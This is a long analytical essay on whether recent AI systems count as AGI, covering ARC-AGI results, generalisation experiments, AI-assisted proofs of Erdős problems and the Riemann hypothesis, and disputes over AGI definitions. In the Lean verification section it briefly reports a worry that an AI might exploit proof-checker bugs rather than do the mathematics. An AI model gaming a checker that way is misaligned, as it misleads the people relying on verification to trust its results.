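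The best evidence on this point concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic finished after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on the previous Opus model by far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits a model that has trained on the genre, though his results can't show what training data Anthropic used. They also don't cover Astra, which scored much higher.

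Even if Astra had practiced on similar games, it still worked out the rules of games it had never seen, in very few moves. But that practice would make the result weaker evidence that it can learn other kinds of tasks. A system that has learned how to learn small grid games may be no better at picking up bookkeeping, just as someone who has done 5,000 crosswords gets quick at new crosswords but not necessarily at other things. The human players also had relevant experience, since many had presumably grown up with video games, but they hadn't spent years preparing for this one format.

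### Programs that know almost nothing

Some very narrow programs also score above zero on these tests. Nicky Case and Nora Danger built one called AlexNot, which has no neural network. Their paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reports that it solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, for $0.000035 each.

AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. In the invented puzzle above, "turn the longest line red" is much shorter than a list of every cell that changes, and it also works on the test grid. AlexNot starts with candidate programs, keeps the more promising ones, varies them and tries again. Hand-written detectors for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search.

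Small neural networks can do well too. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far fewer than an LLM, and it reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters. It resets them to random values for every puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone, and gets 20% on ARC-AGI-1. In an early trial of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, a small network that had learned to predict which actions would change the screen won with 12.58%. Leading LLMs scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, although the games and conditions were different.

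A program that has read nothing can solve some of the puzzles, so they measure something other than stored knowledge, as Chollet intended. But AlexNot can only search for rules about grids, so unlike a person, it could not learn to code an invoice. A modest ARC score is therefore no sign of generality. A perfect score is more impressive, but it still comes from the same kind of task. Case and Danger compare the original ARC-AGI to an early benchmark for recognising handwritten digits. A vision system should be able to read digits, but reading them doesn't show that it can interpret other images.

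None of these programs is known to do well on ARC-AGI-3 as released. Case and Danger have only sketched a design for an AlexNot that would play it.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

The ARC tests can refute a claim of AGI much more easily than they can prove one. A machine that can't pick up a game ordinary people learn in eight minutes fails the learning definition, but a machine that can has shown only one of the many kinds of skill a person can acquire. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it held to that view when Astra got one. It called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" on the same day that OpenAI announced an AGI era.

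It also gave reasons specific to these games. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and one trial is enough to learn what a key does. In most work, one trial isn't enough. A shopkeeper who lowers a price and sells more umbrellas has to consider whether the price or the rain was responsible. The games are also closed, with a fixed goal and a definite moment when the player has won, while a new manager may spend months finding out what her department should be trying to do. Because a game lasts minutes, it can't test whether a system keeps a skill and builds on it next month.

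In January, Chollet and colleagues repeated his practical rule that AGI is here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Under that rule, Astra's success is a reason to look for new tasks. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 should appear in the first quarter of 2027 and will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

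Such a test will be hard to keep within Chollet's rule. The earlier versions were convincing because people recruited from the general public could do them in minutes. If the new tasks require real invention, most people will fail them too, and a machine's failure will be little evidence of whether it learns as a person does. The foundation would need inventions small enough for an untrained adult to make in one sitting, such as a new use for an unfamiliar tool. It would also need a way to score answers that the test's designers had not anticipated.

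## Can current systems go beyond the data they were trained on?

A test of invention must distinguish invention from clever reuse of old material. A system can go beyond its training data by handling new instances of a known kind, new combinations of known parts, or entirely new concepts. Most people have never seen 48,613 × 7,204, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can work it out. A child who knows what "skip" and "twice" mean can combine them to obey "skip twice" the first time she hears it. Negative numbers were a new concept for people who had only counted objects.

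It is often hard to tell a combination of existing concepts from a new one. Even negative numbers look like a combination of ordinary subtraction and the idea of continuing past zero. People tend to recognise a new concept afterwards, by how much more it lets them do.

### Rules with a gap in them

Recombination depends on abstraction. Memorising "walk twice" and "run twice" as two separate commands doesn't help a learner with "skip twice". A learner that has worked out the rule "do the action, then do it again" can apply it to any action it knows. With 20 actions and 10 modifiers like "twice", 30 pieces of knowledge cover 200 commands. If each command can take two modifiers in order, the same 30 pieces cover 2,000.

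But the learner can only fill the gap with something it already has. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) used a version of this argument to explain why he thought LLMs would not become human-level AGI. He called them "closed-scope" systems. They can do many of the tasks that people have left examples of on the internet, far more than any one person can do, so users mistake this range for generality. But the range covers only what people knew when the developers collected the text. He argued that human intelligence is more open-ended, since people have learned to do many tasks now on the internet that nobody had any idea how to do 100 years ago. He concluded that improving LLMs step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI with realistic amounts of computing, though LLMs could be an important part of a different system.

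The argument compares one model with the whole of humanity over a century. Most people who can write software or read a brain scan learned how from someone else, and very few of them invented a new kind of task. A fairer comparison would let many copies of a model work for years and learn from one another's results.

Whether Goertzel was right also depends on what counts as a task. Proving theorems had plenty of examples online in 2023, but proving the Riemann hypothesis had none. He did specify which systems he meant, including LLMs that direct other software, such as a calculator, and excluding systems with radically new architectures or learning methods. An LLM that uses a proof checker falls within his claim, so its discoveries are evidence about whether he was right.

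### Teaching a network to jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported the best-known early experiment on recombination in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They invented a language of 20,910 commands, such as "jump around left and walk twice", each of which translates into a sequence of actions. Neural networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got up to 99.8% of the others right.

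Lake and Baroni then changed which commands they held back from training. The networks saw "jump" only on its own, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and all the other combinations without "jump". The best network correctly carried out 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. In another version, the networks trained on short action sequences and had to produce longer ones, and the best score was 20.8%. So the networks that scored 99.8% had learned something other than rules, and it worked only when very similar commands were in the training data.

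Five years later, Lake and Baroni showed in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in Nature, that a different kind of training could fix much of this. They gave 25 people 14 examples of an invented language, in which words like "dax" and "lug" stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. The people then interpreted new phrases and got 80.7% right. The network, which had only about 1.4 million parameters, practised on some 100,000 small tasks of this type. The words changed meaning from task to task, so the network had to learn how to combine them rather than memorise them. It scored 82.4% on the same test. A network trained in the same way also got fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands wrong.

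The network still failed completely when it had to produce longer sequences than any in its practice tasks. Those tasks had taught it to put new words into familiar patterns, but not to extend the patterns. The experiment does show that neural networks can recombine what they have learned, and that varied training matters more than size.

### Familiar problems with small changes

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested 25 LLMs on new versions of 100 school maths problems from a popular benchmark. They turned each problem into a template so that they could change the names and numbers. Most of the models did somewhat worse on the new versions, but GPT-4o's score hardly changed, so new instances were already a small problem for the strongest models.

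Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores much more. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Across a set of such problems, scores fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and 17.5 for o1-preview, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time. The models had probably learned to use every number they were given, because nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. Children make the same mistake in maths lessons, but the Apple team did not test any, so the experiment can't show how far the models fell short of people.

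### The argument over the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by several of the same researchers, tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. The models could solve small stacks but failed completely on larger ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was failing by about ten discs. Giving the models the solution method made little difference. Close to the point of failure, they also began to reason for less time, although their output limits allowed much more.

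Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude and later called a joke, though its main points were worth checking. One was that the models had to write out every move and could run out of space. This is easy to estimate if each move takes about ten tokens and the limit is 64,000:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
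| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

Lack of space therefore explains failures at about 13 discs or more, but not those at ten. Lawsen also pointed out that models sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, models could write it.

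His other objection, which was decisive, was that the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. In one of the other puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there. This can't be done with six or more pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable river crossings, the models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

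So part of the failure was real, but it was a failure to carry out a long procedure without a mistake. The puzzle is over a century old and its solution is in many textbooks, so it is a poor test of whether models can go beyond their training data. Most people would also lose their place in 1,023 moves, and a programmer would do what Lawsen asked the models to do.

### What a tiny model can show about a large one

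Researchers can rarely find out exactly what an LLM has trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step, as reasoning models do. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD became NOPQ. Another rotated the order of the letters, so ABCD might become BCDA.

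The models were perfect on new strings of the kind they had trained on. But when Zhao and colleagues trained a model on three of the four possible pairs of operations (alphabet then alphabet, alphabet then rotation, rotation then alphabet) and tested it on rotation then rotation, it got 0.01% right. The models also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training. A little training on the new cases fixed the failures, but Zhao and colleagues saw this as a patch, not real generalisation. They concluded that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

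This is convincing for the models they trained but much less so for an LLM, and only partly because of size. Training on only two operations doesn't require a model to learn the general idea of doing any operation twice. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network was also small, but it learned to recombine because its practice tasks kept changing. An LLM's training text is more like that varied practice than like three pairs of operations on four letters.

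### Which of these failures survived into 2026

Developers have since replaced every model in these experiments. The best models could already handle changed numbers in school problems without serious difficulty in 2024. Unfamiliar combinations remained difficult for longer, and Claude Opus 5 still had trouble with one of Guanghan Ning's puzzles in mid-2026. Astra's results on the ARC games in September suggest that this weakness is shrinking too, at least for small games with fixed rules.

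A less formal example comes from a forecast Peter Wildeford posted in November, in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a hint that something had happened. The estimate was reasonable for the world in Claude's training data, where the problem had stood for over 160 years and AI had not yet started solving famous problems. People hadn't adjusted either, and forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

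### Problems that nobody had solved

The answer to an unsolved maths problem can't have been in anybody's training data, so using one avoids a difficulty with all these tests. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, chose 68 that were still open for its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any of them in the benchmark run, which cost roughly $20,000. It disproved problem 74 with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247.

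Across all attempts, Astra solved three more problems, disproving problem 1 and proving problems 548 and 571. It therefore solved 3% of the problems within the budget and 7% without that limit. The five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing. Epoch made between two and five attempts at most of the other problems, and all of those attempts failed.

Mathematicians had not solved any of these 68 problems, so although 7% is low compared with scores on ordinary benchmarks, it is best read as evidence that current systems can sometimes solve such problems, but not reliably. We can't tell much from the score about how new the ideas were. A counterexample can be very clever without containing a new concept, and a proof can come from noticing that a technique from one field applies in another.

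OpenAI published a much larger collection on 6 October 2026, of 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to TNW, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs and finding a way to check that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

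It is harder to say how many of these results matter. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that an AI could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add almost nothing to mathematics. Such variations would be new instances of a known kind, however difficult each one was. But the October release also contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full one. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime, and that the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" without managing to put them together. By his account, the proof recombined existing ideas in a way that the best people in the field had been unable to.

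### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, at a rate that mathematicians can predict on average. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the actual count of primes never strays far from the prediction. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude.

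He did not start from nothing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. The basic trick behind Stepanov's method is easy to follow:

1. To show that an equation has few solutions, build a polynomial that has every solution as a root.
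2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions.
3. If every solution is a root ten times over, it uses up ten of the 1,000, so there are at most 100 solutions. This repetition is called multiplicity.

Checking for repeated roots involves calculus, but whole numbers can't be differentiated, so Alpöge and Claude replaced the multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift is roughly equivalent to one more repetition of a root. Claude suggested making the number of lifts the square root of the length of the sum they were studying, or 1,000 lifts for a sum that runs to a million. Alpöge said this was the line that would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

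His timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. He says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, partly because the argument moved into areas he has not mastered. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

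Alpöge's account is the main evidence for this division of labour, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. He does not claim much of the credit, though, and admits that his description of Claude's parts relies on a machine-written summary. Nobody has shown that Claude would have found the proof if a less expert user had asked for it. When Anthropic made a similar request earlier, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a different new result about the same function, which the company described as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

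### How far people have verified the proof

Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics already written in Lean.) Volunteers had checked four things:

- The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, which experts had examined long before.
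- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools. This rules out a proof of some easier claim with the same name.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The variety of checkers matters because any one of them can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026 and found several in Lean's core and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to. He wrote one of the checkers that accepted the proof, and it comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

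The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a broader version, about a family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland at MIT has verified the broader version too, and that all five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof does not cover some even broader versions.

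The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

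The theorem is about as certain as a new theorem can be, but people don't yet understand the proof. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Some of the difficulty is needless, because Alpöge admitted that he had padded the written version. He also admitted that the length he first gave, more than 250,000 pages, was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. By the end of November, Anthropic had used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, instead credits a team of mathematicians with that version.

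### Was it a leap?

The proof is plainly more than a new instance of a known kind, and it contains at least one remarkable combination, of Stepanov's method with theta lifts. Mathematicians can't say whether it also contains a new concept until they have understood it. Keating's first impression was that its ideas were "completely different", a stronger verdict than he gave on the October result. According to Understanding AI, the proof is still too long and rough to judge.

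Solving a prized problem like this one doesn't by itself show that a system went beyond its training data. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or connecting two areas nobody had connected before. A proof of the second kind would still be a recombination of existing mathematics.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, which this one does not yet do. That is reasonable to want from mathematics, but it is a poor test of whether a machine went beyond its data, because whether the machine found a new route to the theorem doesn't depend on who can follow it. The verdict by their test would also change as soon as somebody wrote a good explanation, and Michael Rubinstein at the University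 of Waterloo has already circulated a draft of one.

A more serious doubt is about the method, because a system that can check its own answers can succeed even if most of them are wrong. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes two Google DeepMind systems that work this way. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million mathematical statements in Lean, and while working on a hard problem it generates millions of similar ones to practise on. AlphaEvolve has an LLM write many candidate solutions as code, keeps the best 10%, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. On 67 problems, it mostly rediscovered the best known answer and occasionally improved on it.

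If one idea in 10,000 works, a system that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one. A person who needed that many attempts would never finish, so people have to generalise well from few examples, but a machine may not have to. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng making a similar objection to the proof. She compares it to flying to the top of Everest in a helicopter, which would be an achievement in helicopters, not in mountaineering.

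But search only works if something narrows down the options, even if only weakly. A proof with 50 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10<sup>50</sup> possible routes, far too many for any computer to try. A checker can reject a bad route at the end, or a bad step along the way, but it can't produce the idea that the chain should be as long as a square root. That idea has to come from generalisation, which here means applying a sense of what usually works to a case where nobody has tried it.

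The checker also makes it less clear what counts as training data, because a model that trains on its own verified attempts is no longer limited to what people have written. Goertzel's closed scope would then keep growing, at least wherever a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz). That would include a lot of mathematics and programming but leave out much of what people do, such as deciding whether a grieving friend wants company.

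### People recombine too

Defenders of current systems reply that human discoveries also build on earlier ideas. Alpöge had Stepanov's proof to work from, and Stepanov had the work of earlier mathematicians. If building on existing ideas disqualifies Claude, it disqualifies nearly everybody. This is right, but it defends only the result. The learning definition depends on how much experience a system needed and how widely its ability to learn applies, and a single theorem doesn't show either. Alpöge learned number theory from a tiny fraction of the text that Claude trained on.

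Discoveries in one field can also come from a very narrow system. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, wonders whether the proof was mathematics' "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that startled experts and turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo had gone beyond the human games it learned from, but it could only play Go. Claude can do much more than mathematics, so the comparison understates its range. But the comparison shows why LeCun can accept the proof and still complain, as NDTV reports, that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

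The discoveries count against the strongest form of Goertzel's claim. If "closed scope" means that an LLM can't produce anything of a kind absent from its training text, the Riemann proof makes that very hard to defend, unless all theorems, including future ones, count as a single kind. It is still defensible to make the weaker claim that no LLM has yet opened up a new field of activity, the way people invented programming or genetics. But AI began to solve famous problems only six months ago, and it takes years to see what an idea leads to, so nobody could have observed an LLM opening up a new field in that time.

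### Einstein's starting point

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has proposed a test for the most demanding kind of novelty. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to about 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The test wouldn't work on a modern LLM, because its training text contains many explanations of relativity.

The 1911 date makes the test demanding and concrete. By then, Einstein had published the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one four-dimensional object, and Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. But nobody had connected these findings by proposing that gravity is the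 curvature of space and time. Even this idea partly combined known parts, and it took Einstein several years, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, to find the right equations.

A fair test would need rules against hindsight. A model that produced 10,000 theories, one of which resembled Einstein's, would pass only if it could pick out that one itself. Mercury's orbit was the obvious check in 1915, and a model could use it too. The examiners would also have to avoid asking questions that only someone who knew the answer would ask. Success would be strong evidence that a machine can form a new concept. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to come up with the theory, so a model's failure would be weak evidence against human-level AGI.

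Researchers in Zurich have already built models that could be a starting point for such a trial. They trained the Ranke-4B family from scratch on historical text, with versions whose knowledge stops at dates such as 1913 and 1929. They wanted to study how people in the past saw the world, not to rediscover physics. Each model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, about 1/250 of the 20 trillion LeCun gives for a typical LLM. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to close that gap. A person could learn the physics of 1911 from a few shelves of books. If a model needs trillions of words to reason well, Hassabis's test may not be fair until someone finds a way to train it on less.

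## Has the bar for AGI been lowered or raised?

Marcus says that AI companies are lowering the bar for AGI so that they can claim to have built it. When Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus called it an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". But analysts at Forrester, the consultancy that quotes him, think AGI is here and that sceptics keep pushing the definition towards superintelligence to avoid admitting it.

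A person or company has moved the bar for AGI only if they set one standard and then changed it as machines got close to meeting it. Two people who have always held different standards haven't moved the bar. We can check whether someone has lowered or raised it by comparing what they said at different times.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

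Brockman came closer to explaining what he meant in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. When the interviewer suggested that real AGI might need to learn continuously, Brockman replied that what mattered was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether it did this by changing its parameters or by writing notes to itself. This is a learning criterion of a sort, but he didn't say how well or how quickly the system must learn, or how to test it.

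Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. According to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. His company, Nvidia, had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This gives Huang a motive to say AGI has arrived, but as TNW notes, it doesn't make the claim false.

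A bigger problem is that Huang had already made the claim in March, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* He based it on the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and on the idea that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) adds that he called the milestone senseless on an earnings call between the two declarations. AGI can't have been achieved in March and then arrived in September unless the word changed its meaning in between, and Huang gave no checkable definition either time.

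Sam Altman was also inconsistent. Days before the launch, he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. But at a preview for customers, he predicted that Astra would invent things that matter and called that "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026).

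### Have the companies lowered it?

OpenAI's best-known written standard is still the Charter's, which covers *most* economically valuable work. Some of the apparent change in the bar comes from news coverage of the launch, which paraphrased this standard loosely. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had once required a system to do *all* such work at least as well as people, and TNW attributed a phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans" to the Charter. A machine that outperformed people at 60% of economically valuable work would meet the Charter's definition but fall far short of Fortune's.

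Brockman did not try to show that Astra met the Charter's wording, and the evidence for it is mixed. Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several tests of professional work. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, an independent test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. It would be odd if the first model to satisfy an economic definition did worse on a broad sample of paid work than the model it replaced. Marcus's accusation is partly fair, because Brockman used the word without holding the model to his own company's definition, but he didn't publish an easier one to replace it.

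Forrester did publish an easier standard in August 2025, before Astra existed. It defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It also described four stages, the first of which, "competent AGI", requires a system to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester says Astra has just reached this stage, though it also says that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run". Forrester deserves credit for publishing its standard in advance, but a system confined to one domain and closely supervised is hardly general or autonomous.

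Ethan Mollick's definition is narrower than the Charter's because it covers only intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, but stricter because it compares AI with human experts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing in November, he asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most experts at most of these tasks, and answered "almost". He pointed out that this test leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. The model had written six working games for a tiny keyboard with no public instructions, but it still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Mollick had suggested the label "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 for o3, a much weaker model, so his verdict has barely changed despite the enormous improvement. He says the unevenness no longer includes simple errors, as it did in 2025.

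Nearly everyone has lowered the bar for physical skill. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* mentions both this prediction and the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Under most current definitions, including those that sceptics use, a machine could qualify as AGI without being able to grease a car or make coffee.

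### Have the sceptics raised it?

Musser writes that after each advance, in chess, Go and then chatbots, the field used to move the bar so that people still cleared it and machines did not. Moving the bar can be reasonable. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that beat the human average on some standard IQ tests and could do nothing else. It showed that a high score on those tests didn't require general intelligence, and it would have been silly to call the program intelligent just to be consistent.

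People also stop valuing an ability when it becomes easy to come by. The psychologist Anna Ivanova observes in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that knowing a lot of facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet. This is a worse reason for raising the bar, because knowing facts shows as much intelligence now as it did then.

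The dates support ARC Prize, which declined to treat a perfect score as proof of AGI months before Astra got one. Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. Chollet's rule, that AGI is here once people can't find tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI, has also stayed the same since at least early 2025. The rule does make it look as if the bar keeps moving, because people look for a new test each time a machine passes one. It could also leave the question open indefinitely, since a failure to find such tasks might only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

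Goertzel's position is harder to assess. His 2025 definition required range and generalisation, but he complained that Astra lacked a creative spark. If he meant that it can't get far beyond what it has learned, he was restating his old requirement. If he meant a kind of originality that most people never show, he has raised the bar. He also told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", so he may not care much about exactly when a machine reaches it.

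Yann LeCun faced the same accusation in November, when he objected that AI still couldn't learn to drive as a teenager does. One user replied that he sounded like people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). But LeCun had used the driving example in a position paper in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so he didn't invent it to avoid admitting defeat. He may still be wrong about what it proves.

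### Eight tasks out of ten

Forrester specifically accuses Marcus of helping to write *A Definition of AGI* and then, when Astra appeared, shifting the debate to ten requirements taken from a bet. The dates don't support this. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed the bet on 30 December 2024, ten months before *A Definition of AGI* came out. Brundage, a policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress.

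If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They described four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring experts and four as testing the limits of the most proficient people, which matches the order of their list:

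| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
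| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

The rules are meant to exclude a collection of ten separate programs and excuses about cost. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some extent, but they can't build it for that task alone. A success counts if it is technically feasible for a modest sum, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges decides what counts.

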